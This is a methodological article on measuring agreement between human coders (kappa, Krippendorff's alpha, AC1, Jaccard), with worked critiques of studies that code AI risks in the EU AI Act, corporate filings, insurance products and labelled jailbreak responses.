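| Set | Unanimous | Agreement between pairs | Share of the rarer label | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
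|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 95% | 6% | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Puzzler | 64% | 76% | 35% | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The three people disagreed on eight DAN responses and 36 Puzzler responses, yet the kappas are nearly the same. The rarer label was used so little in the DAN set that at most three responses can have received it from all three people. The 6% is hard to check against the paper's test results because the paper reports identical results for DAN and another attack, AutoDAN.

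Two other sets have complete agreement and a reported kappa of 1.000, but the test results imply that one contains only safe responses and the other only unsafe ones. Kappa is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares labels that two language models gave to research papers, treats kappa as undefined when every paper has the same label. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) instead reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed in all 14 cases. The choice affects averages. The mean kappa in *CourtGuard* is 0.786, but it would be 0.72 without the two single-label sets and 0.56 if they counted as zero. In a taxonomy with 314 categories, kappa would be undefined for most categories in any one document, so the average could vary widely depending on how those categories were counted.

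Cohen's kappa is also exactly zero when one coder never uses the rarer label and the other does, no matter how often. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described in social media comments.

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to risk coding. Three experts checked 50 records, each linking a proposed use of AI to a risk from the MIT repository's taxonomy. For each record, they could answer yes, no or unclear to three questions. *LITMUS* reports percent agreement and AC1 but not kappa, so the kappa in the table is an estimate based on its figures.

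| Question | Agreement between pairs | AC1 | Fleiss' kappa (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the risk scenario fit the stated use? | 87% | 0.86 | about 0.03 |
| Is the supporting text relevant? | 67% | 0.58 | about 0.27 |
| Is the link between text and scenario labelled correctly? | 62% | 0.52 | about 0.07 |

The question with the highest raw agreement has the lowest kappa. About 93% of the answers to it were the same, and the experts never unanimously chose any other answer. These 50 records therefore provide almost no evidence of how well the experts can spot scenarios that don't fit.

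### Whether alpha and kappa are unfair to rare categories

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox, and many researchers now treat it as a defect in kappa. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the backlash against the withdrawal of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two coders applied ten yes/no codes to 1,482 posts. On average, agreement was 94.9%, AC1 was 0.93, and alpha and kappa were about 0.51. The study uses AC1 as its main measure because several codes were very rare.

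The critics also have experimental evidence. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, asked more than 300 people to judge the lengths of bars on a screen, which the researchers had set and so knew. They estimated chance agreement as twice the rate at which pairs of people agreed on a wrong answer, and subtracted it from total agreement to get the "true" reliability. They assembled 384 sets of 100 paired judgements that varied in difficulty, number of categories and how unevenly the right answers were distributed.

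In the most uneven sets, which had a 99-to-1 split, true reliability averaged 0.56, while AC1 averaged 0.62 and alpha 0.045. Across all the sets, alpha was about 31 percentage points too low on average, while percent agreement was 13 points too high. Percent agreement also tracked differences in true reliability between sets better than any other coefficient. Zhao and colleagues conclude that alpha and kappa are based on the false assumption that people guess whenever possible, when in fact they guess reluctantly and mostly on hard items.

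That is good evidence about how people guess, but it does not settle whether alpha is wrong. In the 99-to-1 sets, only one item in 100 had the rarer answer, but pairs disagreed on about 31. Almost every judgement that departed from the common answer was therefore a mistake, and anyone using those judgements to find the rare item would be right to distrust them.

This is close to Krippendorff's position. He interprets an alpha of zero to mean that coders cannot distinguish among the units, or that they assign codes at random, each as often as it occurs overall. If nearly every code is "no", the data contain little evidence that the coders can tell the categories apart. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he therefore requires a sample large enough to represent the diversity of the material. His critics reply in *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016) that he has arbitrarily redefined intercoder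 reliability, which they take to be the degree of agreement between coders' ratings.

A hypothetical example shows what each side gets right. Suppose two coders each catch 90% of the clauses on a subject and wrongly flag 2% of the others, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the clauses concern the subject, kappa is 0.78. If only 2% do, kappa is 0.42. The coders are as skilled as before, so the critics are right that kappa is a poor measure of coders' skill. But more than half of the flags are now wrong, so Krippendorff is right that the data are less trustworthy. AC1 also changes, rising from 0.78 to 0.95 even as the flags become less accurate.

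AC1 can also be high when coders aren't reading the text. If two people each mark three of 100 clauses at random, there is a 91% chance that they will mark none of the same clauses. They would then agree on 94% of the clauses, with an AC1 of 0.94 and an alpha just below zero. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model instead of repairing the same measure.

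For a risk taxonomy, what usually matters is whether another team would find the same risks in the same clauses. Alpha and positive agreement measure this better than AC1, which adds little when a category is very rare because it is then almost identical to percent agreement. But a low alpha based on a few marked clauses is weak evidence that the coding is unreliable. In the rare-category example, the 95% bootstrap interval around 0.32 runs from just below zero to about 0.80, because more than a third of the resamples omit the only clause that both coders marked. According to AgreeStat, a website about agreement statistics, the standard error of kappa stays above 0.3 for some patterns of ratings, however many units researchers add.

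### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often judge an agreement figure against a fixed cut-off. The two best-known sets come from different fields and conflict with each other.

Krippendorff recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800. These figures began as a working rule in a 1960s study of violence on American television, in which he took part. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, repeats the cut-offs but adds that the right level depends on how people will use the results and should be stricter where lives are affected.

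Landis and Koch, writing about medical and biological data in 1977, divided kappa into bands. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but offered them as a useful guide.

A coefficient of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" to Landis and Koch but too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. The average of 0.786 in *CourtGuard* is also "substantial" but falls short of Krippendorff's 0.800 threshold. Landis and Koch's bands can also label the same ratings differently depending on the coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, reports one comparison of psychiatric diagnoses in which agreement was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial"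 by AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the bands are inappropriate for AC1 because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

How much agreement is enough depends on what the codes are for, so a fixed cut-off is not sufficient. In the rare-category example, each coder marked three clauses, but they agreed on only one of the five marked between them. A team that wanted to know how often the policies mention the subject would get the same answer from either coder, but a team that wanted a list of the clauses would have a serious problem. More disagreement is acceptable in a draft list of possible risks than in a ranking of companies, because readers can check and discard a doubtful entry, while an error in a ranking is harder to see.

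### What to report for each category

The most useful report gives the raw counts, so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. It should also give the prevalence, positive agreement, and alpha with its confidence interval. The table shows these figures for the two categories in the worked example and for a third that neither coder used.

| Category | Both yes | One yes | Both no | Prevalence | Positive agreement | Alpha (95% interval) |
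|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 48 | 4 | 48 | 50% | 0.96 | 0.92 (0.84 to 0.98) |
| Rare | 1 | 4 | 95 | 3% | 0.33 | 0.32 (−0.03 to 0.80) |
| Unused | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | undefined | undefined |

Prevalence here is the average of the two coders' shares of yes codes, since the true share is unknown. The rare category would fail a single threshold of 0.667 even though its interval extends well above that level, so "too few cases to tell" is a more accurate verdict. Researchers who report an average across categories should also report how many categories they left out as undefined.

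Collecting more clauses helps, but slowly. If both coders mark one clause in 100, a team would need about 3,000 clauses to get 30 that both had marked. The team could save work by coding only the likely clauses found by a keyword search and a random sample of the rest. But this would raise the category's prevalence in the sample, and therefore alpha, so the result would not apply to the full documents unless the team weighted the two groups by their real sizes. The bootstrap should also resample each group separately, as *Whose Safety?* does.

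## How a codebook is written and tested: four raters and the EU AI Act

Low agreement on a category often means that the written instructions are unclear and coders interpret them differently. Teams reduce this problem by writing a detailed codebook and revising it after trial runs. They then need to test the finished version on text the coders haven't already discussed.

### From first draft to final test

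Each category needs a definition, rules about what to include and exclude, and examples. Borderline examples are the most useful, since coders seldom need help with easy clauses. A made-up entry for AIR 2024's category of advice in heavily regulated industries might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | A rule that restricts the use of AI to give advice in fields where advisers need a licence |
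| Include | Bans on unlicensed practice; rules that a professional must review the advice |
| Exclude | False claims of expertise, which belong under "Misrepresentation" |
| Borderline example | Gemma's ban on misleading claims of expertise in government services: code as "Misrepresentation", because the clause is about the claim and not the advice |

AIR 2024 put government services under advice, which may conflict with the last row. But coders using that row would at least classify the clause the same way as each other.

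Coders then practise on some text and discuss where their codes differ. Krippendorff warns that thorough but undocumented training produces deceptively high agreement, because later coders will have only the written instructions. Anything useful from the discussions therefore has to go into the codebook.

Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, recommend testing agreement between coders three times. During training, coders try the codebook informally on a few units, ideally from outside the material they will later code. They then independently code a pilot sample of about 30 units. If agreement is too low, the team revises the codebook and trains the coders further. The third test, which provides the published figure, takes place during the main coding and uses a representative sample of at least 50 units or 10% of the material. Lombard and colleagues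 allow this sample to include pilot units if the pilot went well, but new units give a stricter test.

*Graphing the Everyday* (2026), a study about modelling people's daily routines, tested its codes on different statements from those used to revise them. Two of its authors wrote 27 codes and independently applied them to 20% of 221 interview statements. After discussing every disagreement, they coded a separate 10% and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. One of them then coded the rest, while the other checked a random 29% (kappa 0.79). Revising the codes before testing them on separate statements is the right order, but that test had only about 22 statements for 27 codes, so it provides little evidence of any single code's reliability.

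The same two people wrote the codebook and were the coders in its test. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* calls this internal reliability, meaning that the result may be replicable only within the team that created and revised the codebook. A risk taxonomy meant for public use needs external reliability, which requires coders who had no part in writing the codebook.

In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) describe a taxonomy that a working group of volunteers revised over nine rounds of annotation. The volunteers produced over 1,000 annotations of 39 AI incidents, and the group calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident to find contentious definitions. Abercrombie and colleagues expected the average alpha to rise as the taxonomy improved. However, alpha can also rise because volunteers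 learn how their colleagues think, and nobody outside the group had yet tested the taxonomy.

Finally, a team needs an adjudication rule, which turns differing codes into one final code. Lombard and colleagues list four options: choosing one coder's decision at random, taking a majority vote among an odd number of coders, asking an expert to break ties, or discussing the case. Of 137 published content analyses that mentioned intercoder reliability, 74% didn't say whether or how the coders resolved their differences.

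### Cutting the AI Act into 87 requirements

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, applied many of these steps to Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which cover high-risk AI systems. They asked what share of the requirements directly concern AI-specific risks, and which ones. The articles are continuous legal prose, so the team first had to decide what counted as one requirement.

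The team began with the smallest numbered or lettered part of each article. If a part contained several blocks of text, the team separated them. It also split any block with more than one "shall", "must" or "may", since each of these verbs usually introduces a new obligation or permission. In Article 9.6, for example, high-risk systems "shall be tested" and testing "shall ensure" certain things, so the team split it into two requirements. When a list gave the subject and verb only in its first line, the team applied them to every item.

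These rules produced 111 candidates. The team then removed

- four from Article 8, which only states that systems must meet the articles that follow (leaving 107);
- seven that use "may" and so give permission (leaving 100);
- six addressed to the European Commission, to the bodies that assess products, or to parts of the Act itself (leaving 94);
- seven that merely introduce other requirements (leaving 87).

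Schnitzer and colleagues argue that anyone who applies the same rules to the same text will get the same 87 requirements. This is plausible for the steps that rely on numbering and verbs. The last exclusion takes more judgement because someone has to decide whether a sentence imposes a duty of its own, and the paper reports no test in which a second person made those decisions. The count matters because it is the denominator of the study's main percentage. A team that treated Article 9.6 as one requirement about testing would have had a slightly smaller denominator.

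### Three categories and four raters

The codebook had three categories. AI-risk requirements directly address risks specific to AI and their sources. Process requirements oblige a provider to set up or run a management process, and documentation requirements oblige it to produce, keep or disclose a particular document or record. Some requirements fit two categories, so raters could add a secondary category to their primary one. Article 9.1, for example, requires providers to establish a risk management system and also to document it.

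Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research rated the requirements. They began with a pilot set of 21, three from each of Articles 9 to 15. They coded these independently, reconciled their differences, revised the codebook and coded the same 21 again. They repeated this until Fleiss' kappa reached 0.61 for every category and the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters exceeded 0.61, the start of Landis and Koch's "substantial" band. The raters then independently classified all 87 requirements, including the pilot set.

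| Category | Fleiss' kappa | Lowest pair of raters | Highest pair of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-risk | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Process | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Documentation | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Primary category | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Schnitzer and colleagues attribute the high figure for documentation to fairly unambiguous wording and the low figure for AI-risk to the expertise needed to recognise a risk source. Unfortunately, both of their research questions depend on the AI-risk category.

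The differences between pairs are large. In every row, the lowest figure is for a pair that includes the second rater, and the highest is for the third and fourth raters, who tie with another pair for documentation. The study would have reported a kappa of 0.77 for AI-risk if it had used only the third and fourth raters, but 0.46 if it had used only the second and third. Both pairs had the same instructions, and neither had easier text.

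### A vote weighted by confidence

The team needed one final category for each requirement. A simple majority vote would have ignored how sure the raters were, so Schnitzer and colleagues asked for low, medium or high confidence in each label and weighted the votes accordingly. For each category c, the score is

score(c) = Σ w_j r_cj,

where r_cj is 1 if rater j assigned the category and 0 if not, and w_j is 0.33, 0.66 or 1.00 for low, medium or high confidence. The sum runs over the four raters, and the category with the highest score wins. If two categories tie, the raters discuss the requirement and decide together.

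Suppose the raters split evenly over one requirement:

| Rater | Category | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | AI-risk | High | 1.00 |
| Second | AI-risk | Low | 0.33 |
| Third | Process | Medium | 0.66 |
| Fourth | Process | Low | 0.33 |

AI-risk scores 1.33 and process scores 0.99, so the requirement is classified as AI-risk. Weighting ratings by confidence makes sense if confident raters are more often right, but if some raters simply feel surer than others, their opinions count for more throughout the study.

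The rounded weights also let one rater outvote three. If one rater chooses AI-risk with high confidence and the other three choose process with low confidence, AI-risk wins by 1.00 to 0.99. With exact thirds as weights, the scores would tie and the raters would discuss the case. The paper doesn't report how often the weighted vote differed from a simple majority, so this may never have happened.

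### How the adjudication rule changes the headline

The weighted vote classified 27 requirements (31%) as AI-risk, 40 (46%) as process and 20 (23%) as documentation. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the requirements directly address AI-specific risks. But at least one rater gave the AI-risk code to 44 requirements (51%), so a rule that counted any rater's AI-risk code would have produced a narrow majority.

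Requiring all four raters to agree would have given a much lower figure. The paper doesn't report this number, but its other results allow an estimate. The raters described the risk source in their own words whenever they chose AI-risk, which produced 107 labels for the 44 requirements. If each AI-risk code came with exactly one label, a kappa of 0.61 implies that all four raters chose AI-risk for only 15 to 18 requirements. At least nine of the final 27 would then have had a dissenting rater.

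| Rule for counting an AI-risk requirement | Requirements | Share of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rater chose AI-risk | 44 | 51% |
| AI-risk won the weighted vote | 27 | 31% |
| All four raters chose AI-risk (estimated) | 15 to 18 | 17% to 21% |

Schnitzer and colleagues used the vote to calculate their percentage but a more lenient rule to compile their list of 40 risk sources, such as "Data poisoning", "Automation bias" and "Incomplete data". According to the abstract, the list is derived from the AI-risk requirements, but it draws on the labels from all 44 requirements, including the 17 that ended up in another category. One entry, on insufficient traceability, comes from Article 12.2, although none of Article 12's requirements ended up in the AI-risk category. The list also cites four provisions of Article 13, where only two requirements were voted AI-risk, so at least one more entry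 must come entirely from requirements in other categories.

Using two rules is defensible because an engineer looking for risks to check would rather have a few doubtful entries than miss a real one. Schnitzer and colleagues kept the extra labels for this reason. But the 31% and the 40 risk sources apply to different sets of requirements, so it would be wrong to say that 31% of the requirements contain 40 risk sources.

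### Article 9 as a problem of definition

Article 9 requires providers to have a risk management system that identifies and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The final count of AI-risk requirements in this article is zero, though a reader might expect many.

| Article | Requirements | AI-risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
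| 10: Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: Transparency | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Schnitzer and colleagues explain that the process label describes the kind of obligation and doesn't mean that Article 9 is unrelated to risk. The article requires providers to look for risks but doesn't name particular sources, so raters can't extract a list of risk sources from it. The general standard ISO 31000 takes a similar approach for any organisation.

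But someone else could reasonably say that a duty to find and reduce every foreseeable risk of an AI system addresses AI risks more directly than a rule about data collection does. If all 18 of Article 9's requirements counted as AI-risk, the total would rise from 27 to 45, or 52% of all requirements. If the study left Article 9 out as a separate framework, the share would be 27 out of 69, or 39%. Adding more raters who follow the same codebook wouldn't show which of these definitions is best.

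The choice also affects how to interpret the result. Schnitzer and colleagues count zero AI-risk requirements in Article 9 and take this as a sign that the Act deliberately leaves providers to identify specific risks. That reading of the law may well be correct, but the zero is weak evidence for it, because a codebook that assigns general risk management duties to the process category would produce a zero whatever the lawmakers intended. Adding a borderline rule for general duties and reporting the percentage under both definitions would make this clear to readers.

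### Weaknesses in the test

Piloting until agreement reaches a threshold is common and useful, since each round can expose an unclear rule. But the last pilot score is a poor estimate of how well the codebook works, because the team stops when the score is high. If an unclear codebook had a one-in-five chance of passing each round by luck, and every round used new text, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five rounds. When raters repeat the same 21 requirements, they may also remember the answers they agreed on. Schnitzer and colleagues don't say how many rounds they needed.

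They later measured agreement on the full set, which is better evidence. But the raters had already discussed 21 of the 87 requirements (24%), and there is no separate figure for the other 66. If kappa for AI-risk was 0.80 on the 21 pilot requirements and the raters used the category equally often in both groups, the overall kappa of 0.61 would imply about 0.55 for the 66 new requirements, below the study's own threshold. If agreement was no higher on the pilot set than elsewhere, kappa for the new requirements would also be about 0.61. Anyone with the raters' original codes could calculate the actual figure.

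Sampling error is another reason not to rely on the threshold. A 95% interval around the kappa of 0.61, calculated from the estimated pattern of votes above, runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.7, so the study can't show whether the same raters would reach 0.61 on a new set of similar requirements.

The choice of raters limits what the study can show about other users. All four worked at the same institution and had similar training. Krippendorff advises against recruiting close acquaintances and wants coders who represent the people who will act on the data. For the AI Act, those people include lawyers and regulators. Schnitzer and colleagues chose AI specialists because recognising an AI risk source takes technical knowledge, but they acknowledge that the raters' similarity may explain some of their consistency. They also say that agreement within such a group shows that people can apply the codebook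 reproducibly, not that they apply it correctly. They call for repeating the study with legal and other specialists, and at other institutions.

They also present the 40 risk sources as a minimum. The study excludes the Act's prohibited practices, its rules for general-purpose models and its recitals. Some entries are much broader than others. For example, "model poisoning" has its own entry alongside a general entry for cybersecurity attacks, although it is one kind of cybersecurity attack. As with AIR 2024, the count therefore depends partly on how finely the team divided the risks.

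### Independent coding and negotiated agreement

Two researchers turned the raters' labels into the final list. They worked separately at first, without knowing which rater had written which label, and merged labels that meant the same thing. They kept only those they could trace to the legal text, then compared their versions and discussed the differences until they agreed. Schnitzer and colleagues call this negotiated agreement. They don't report how closely the two versions matched before the discussion, so the reliability of the number 40 is unknown.

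Discussion can greatly raise agreement between coders. In *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013), a lead researcher and a student assistant coded interviews about economic policy with 60 codes. Working separately, they agreed on 54% of the codes that at least one of them had used. After discussion, they agreed on 96%. In the disagreements they settled, the assistant gave way 69% of the time and the lead researcher 31%.

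The assistant may have given way because the lead researcher knew the subject better, or because contradicting a professor is awkward. Campbell and colleagues say it is probably impossible to be sure, but they doubt rank was a serious problem. The two had worked together comfortably for months, the lead researcher also conceded often, and 9% of their disagreements remained unresolved.

Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, is less optimistic. In one of Halpin's own projects, team members often conceded the code for one passage in return for support on another. In another project, a medical illustrator often deferred to a senior researcher despite having useful insights into the interviews. Among other remedies, Halpin suggests comparing codes anonymously before any discussion and appointing someone to argue against the dominant reading. Schnitzer and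 colleagues' use of labels without raters' names offers some of the same protection, since neither researcher could favour a senior rater's wording.

Only independent coding can test the written instructions, because coders who talk hear each other's reasons and may defer to each other. However, discussion can correct slips and bring in knowledge that some coders lack. For example, a lawyer might explain a term that three engineers had misread, whereas the engineers would win an equally weighted vote. A team can get both benefits by saving the independent codes and calculating agreement from them before anyone talks. It should then record who changed each code and why. If the discussion leads to a new rule in the codebook, the team needs new text to test it on.

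## How far people agree when they code AI risks in company documents

Research on company documents mostly uses annual reports, stock market filings and statements of principle. These describe risks in continuous prose, much of it written for investors, whereas a usage policy is usually a short list of prohibited uses. Coders can find it hard to decide whether a paragraph about "responsible AI" acknowledges a risk, but easy to see that a ban on gambling names a prohibited use. Agreement figures from reports and filings therefore apply only partly to usage policies. They are most relevant to the choice between neighbouring categories, such as fraud and disinformation, which coders face in both kinds of text.

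### Passages from 200 large companies

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked in *Unmitigated?* which AI risks the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. They sampled the 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900, and collected 539 documents, including an annual report from each company. Searching these for 165 terms gave them 7,085 passages, most up to about 2,000 characters long. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to classify whether each passage acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which of the 24 risks in the MIT repository's taxonomy. They also used it to identify mitigations, meaning actions that reduce a risk.

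To check the model, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages.

| Question | Measure | Between people | Between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any risk? | Cohen's kappa | 0.43 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| Which risks? | Mean Jaccard similarity | 0.48 to 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Does it report any mitigation? | Cohen's kappa | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.64 to 0.87 |
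| Which mitigations? | Not named, probably Jaccard | 0.24 to 0.42 | 0.25 to 0.48 |

Each range covers different pairs of coders. The paper doesn't state how many coders took part, but a range requires at least two pairs, and so at least three people. On the first question, the best pair's agreement would just about support tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's cut-offs, while the worst pair's would fall far short. Saeri and colleagues stratified the sample by whether a passage acknowledged a risk. Since kappa depends on prevalence, the same coders might have had different kappas on a simple random sample.

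The model generally agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, although the ranges overlap.

Jaccard similarity is the share of the risks chosen by either coder that both chose, and it equals one minus the Jaccard distance. In one of the paper's examples, Intel warns that generative models may amplify society's biases and that people can use them to spread "misinformation, phishing emails, or social engineering attacks". The paper labels this passage as discrimination and fraud. A coder who chose only discrimination would match one label out of two, for a similarity of 0.5. A coder who chose discrimination and disinformation would match one out of three, or 0.33, even though the passage mentions misinformation.

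A mean of about 0.5 could come from partial matches everywhere, or from perfect matches on half of the passages and none on the rest. One way to interpret it is to suppose that coders sometimes miss a risk but never add a wrong one. If each coder independently finds a share q of the risks, the expected similarity is

q ÷ (2 − q).

The range of 0.48 to 0.64 would then mean that each coder finds roughly 65% to 78% of the risks. Real coders also add risks that others would reject, so these percentages are only rough.

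The mean also depends on how the calculation treats passages in which neither coder found a risk, and the paper doesn't explain this. Suppose 200 of the 500 passages were of this kind. If each counted as a perfect match, an overall mean of 0.56 would imply a mean of only 0.27 for the other 300. If the calculation left them out, the mean for the other 300 would be 0.56.

People also coded the same passages for mitigations. They agreed somewhat better on whether a company reported a mitigation than on whether it acknowledged a risk, but much less on which mitigation it was. Saeri and colleagues attribute this to a draft list of mitigations whose categories were hard to tell apart, and to company statements that gave too little detail. They therefore published only the share of companies that reported any mitigation (71 of the largest 100). Dropping a finding because coders couldn't agree on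 it is a good use of a reliability test, and few studies in this field have done it.

### From passages to companies

The paper's headline figures describe companies. For example, 32% of the largest 100 acknowledged no AI risk, and 41% acknowledged discrimination. These figures come from a human reviewer's 4,800 decisions about whether each of 200 companies acknowledged each of 24 risks. The reviewer could see the model's labels, the quotes it selected and the original documents. Saeri and colleagues report no test in which a second person made the same decisions, so the reliability of the final codes is unknown.

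Agreement on individual passages is a poor substitute for agreement on whole companies. One clear acknowledgement is enough for a company to count as acknowledging a risk, and there were about 35 passages per company on average. A company that often discusses discrimination will therefore probably get the right code even if the model or the reviewer misreads a few passages. For rare risks, a single judgement can decide the result. Only one company in the sample counts as acknowledging "competitive dynamics", the risk that a race between AI developers leads them to release unsafe systems. The evidence is a remark by the publisher Wolters Kluwer that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners or skip steps", which another reviewer might have read as a warning about rival products. Wolters Kluwer is outside the top 100, where each sampled company represents nine, so that one decision produces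 the paper's estimate that 0.9% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge the risk.

The reviewer also started from the model's classifications, which works well for catching risks the model wrongly reported but is less likely to reveal those it overlooked. A second reviewer who saw the same labels might repeat the same omissions, so a strict test would need someone to read at least some companies' passages without seeing the model's output.

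### Four kinds of risk in SEC filings

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, worked with shorter units. Public companies in the United States must file a yearly report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and one section of it lists the most significant risks to the company. The team took 495 sentences about AI from the 2024 filings of 50 companies and removed 51 that didn't describe a risk, such as headings and vague mentions. Two authors independently coded the remaining 444, reading the surrounding text where necessary, and could give a sentence several labels.

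The table gives the published agreement and kappa for each category. The last two columns are estimates from those figures, assuming both coders used each label equally often. Overlap is the share of sentences that both coders marked, out of those that at least one marked.

| Category | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share of sentences (estimated) | Overlap (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 90% | 0.80 | 50% | 82% |
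| Competitive | 82% | 0.60 | 34% | 58% |
| Reputational | 95.5% | 0.75 | 10% | 63% |
| Societal | 93% | 0.82 | 26% | 77% |

Reputational risk has the highest percent agreement but only the third-highest kappa. It is the rarest category, so two people who each assigned it at random to 10% of the sentences would agree on 82% of them. The coders disagreed about it in only about 20 sentences, but that is a lot for a label each used about 44 times.

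Agreement is lowest for competitive risk on every measure. The paper doesn't explain why, but part of the reason may be that many filings are vague. Meta, for example, warns that there is no assurance that AI will benefit its business, "including our efficiency or profitability". One coder might read this as a fear of falling behind competitors, and another as a general disclaimer that belongs in no particular category.

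The two coders agreed well on which sentences described societal risk (kappa = 0.82). They classified the specific societal risks using the MIT taxonomy, as Saeri and colleagues did, but the paper doesn't report how well they agreed on these finer codes. Some of its findings depend on them, including that no sentence mentioned environmental harm or dangerous capabilities. That finding is fairly safe, because the coders discussed their disagreements and so would have discussed any sentence that only one of them had coded as either risk. The relative frequency of other risks, such as privacy and misuse, is less certain.

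Two researchers drew up the categories after coding and discussing some of the risk statements. They were probably the same two authors who coded the test, so it may have included sentences they already knew. As in the EU AI Act study, the result shows how well a team can agree using its own codebook, and coders from outside the team might agree less.

### Three coders and an insurance table

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, studied whether insurers cover losses caused by AI. Their unit was a pair: one threat, such as deepfake fraud, and one insurance product or exclusion clause. With 55 threats and 26 products, they had 1,430 pairs. Three people independently gave each pair one of four codes, using the same collection of public material:

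- affirmative, if the insurer publicly claims to cover the threat;
- silent, if the product neither clearly covers nor excludes it;
- excluded;
- no public position.

The coders used language models to help find sources and suggest how the rules might apply, but people made every final decision. Even so, three coders who see the same suggestion may agree partly because of it.

The paper gives no agreement figure and refers to supplementary material for the statistics. Percent agreement would make the coding look more reliable than it was, because 68% of the pairs were coded as having no public position. Coders who assigned the four codes at random, in the same proportions as the final coding, would agree on about half of the pairs, so 80% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.6.

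When the coders disagreed, they discussed the evidence. If they still disagreed, they used the more cautious code. A disputed "affirmative" became "silent", and a disputed "excluded" became "silent" or "no public position". This makes sense for a buyer of insurance, who could lose money by relying on cover that doesn't exist. But "silent" then covers both products whose wording is unclear and products whose wording the coders couldn't agree on.

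The rule may also affect the main result. Leung and colleagues report 243 affirmative pairs, 127 silent and 91 excluded, so affirmative positions outnumber the other two combined by 25. Downgrading disputed affirmative pairs shrinks that majority, which is cautious. But changing a disputed exclusion to "no public position" removes the pair from the comparison, which enlarges the majority. If the rule did this 26 times, affirmative positions would be a narrow minority without those changes. The supplementary record of each coder's votes should show whether this happened.

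### Comparing the tasks

The three studies differ in their documents, codebooks and coders, so any explanation of why their results differ is tentative. A fourth study, *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), can't be added to the comparison because only one person labelled its 474 passages from British annual reports.

| Study | Unit | People | Categories | Agreement between people |
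|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Passage of up to about 2,000 characters | At least three | Any risk or none | Kappa 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Same passages | At least three | 24 risks | Mean Jaccard 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Sentence, with context | Two | Four kinds of risk | Kappa 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Leung and colleagues | Threat and insurance product | Three | Four codes | No figure in the paper |

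The kappas for whether a text mentions a risk are mostly lower than those for the four risk types in SEC filings. The SEC coders had an advantage, though, because the team had already removed the sentences without a risk. Their test therefore didn't measure agreement on whether a risk was present, which the coders in *Unmitigated?* often disagreed about. In a study that starts from whole documents, disagreements about presence and type would add up.

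The number of categories probably matters more. In the SEC filings, the estimated overlap for the four broad categories is between 58% and 82%, while people choosing among 24 risks reached a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. These measures are only roughly comparable, since one averages over sentences within a category and the other over passages. The best evidence would be two agreement figures for the same sentences, one for the broad category of societal risk and one for the MIT taxonomy's finer divisions. The SEC team has the codes to calculate both.

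Longer passages contain more risks to miss, which can lower agreement on some measures but not others. If each coder independently finds 80% of the risks in a passage and never adds a wrong one, the expected Jaccard similarity is 0.67 whether the passage names one risk or three. But the chance that both coders choose exactly the same set falls from 68% for one risk to 31% for three. Passage length therefore can't by itself explain the Jaccard figures in *Unmitigated?*, unless longer text also leads coders to see risks that aren't there.

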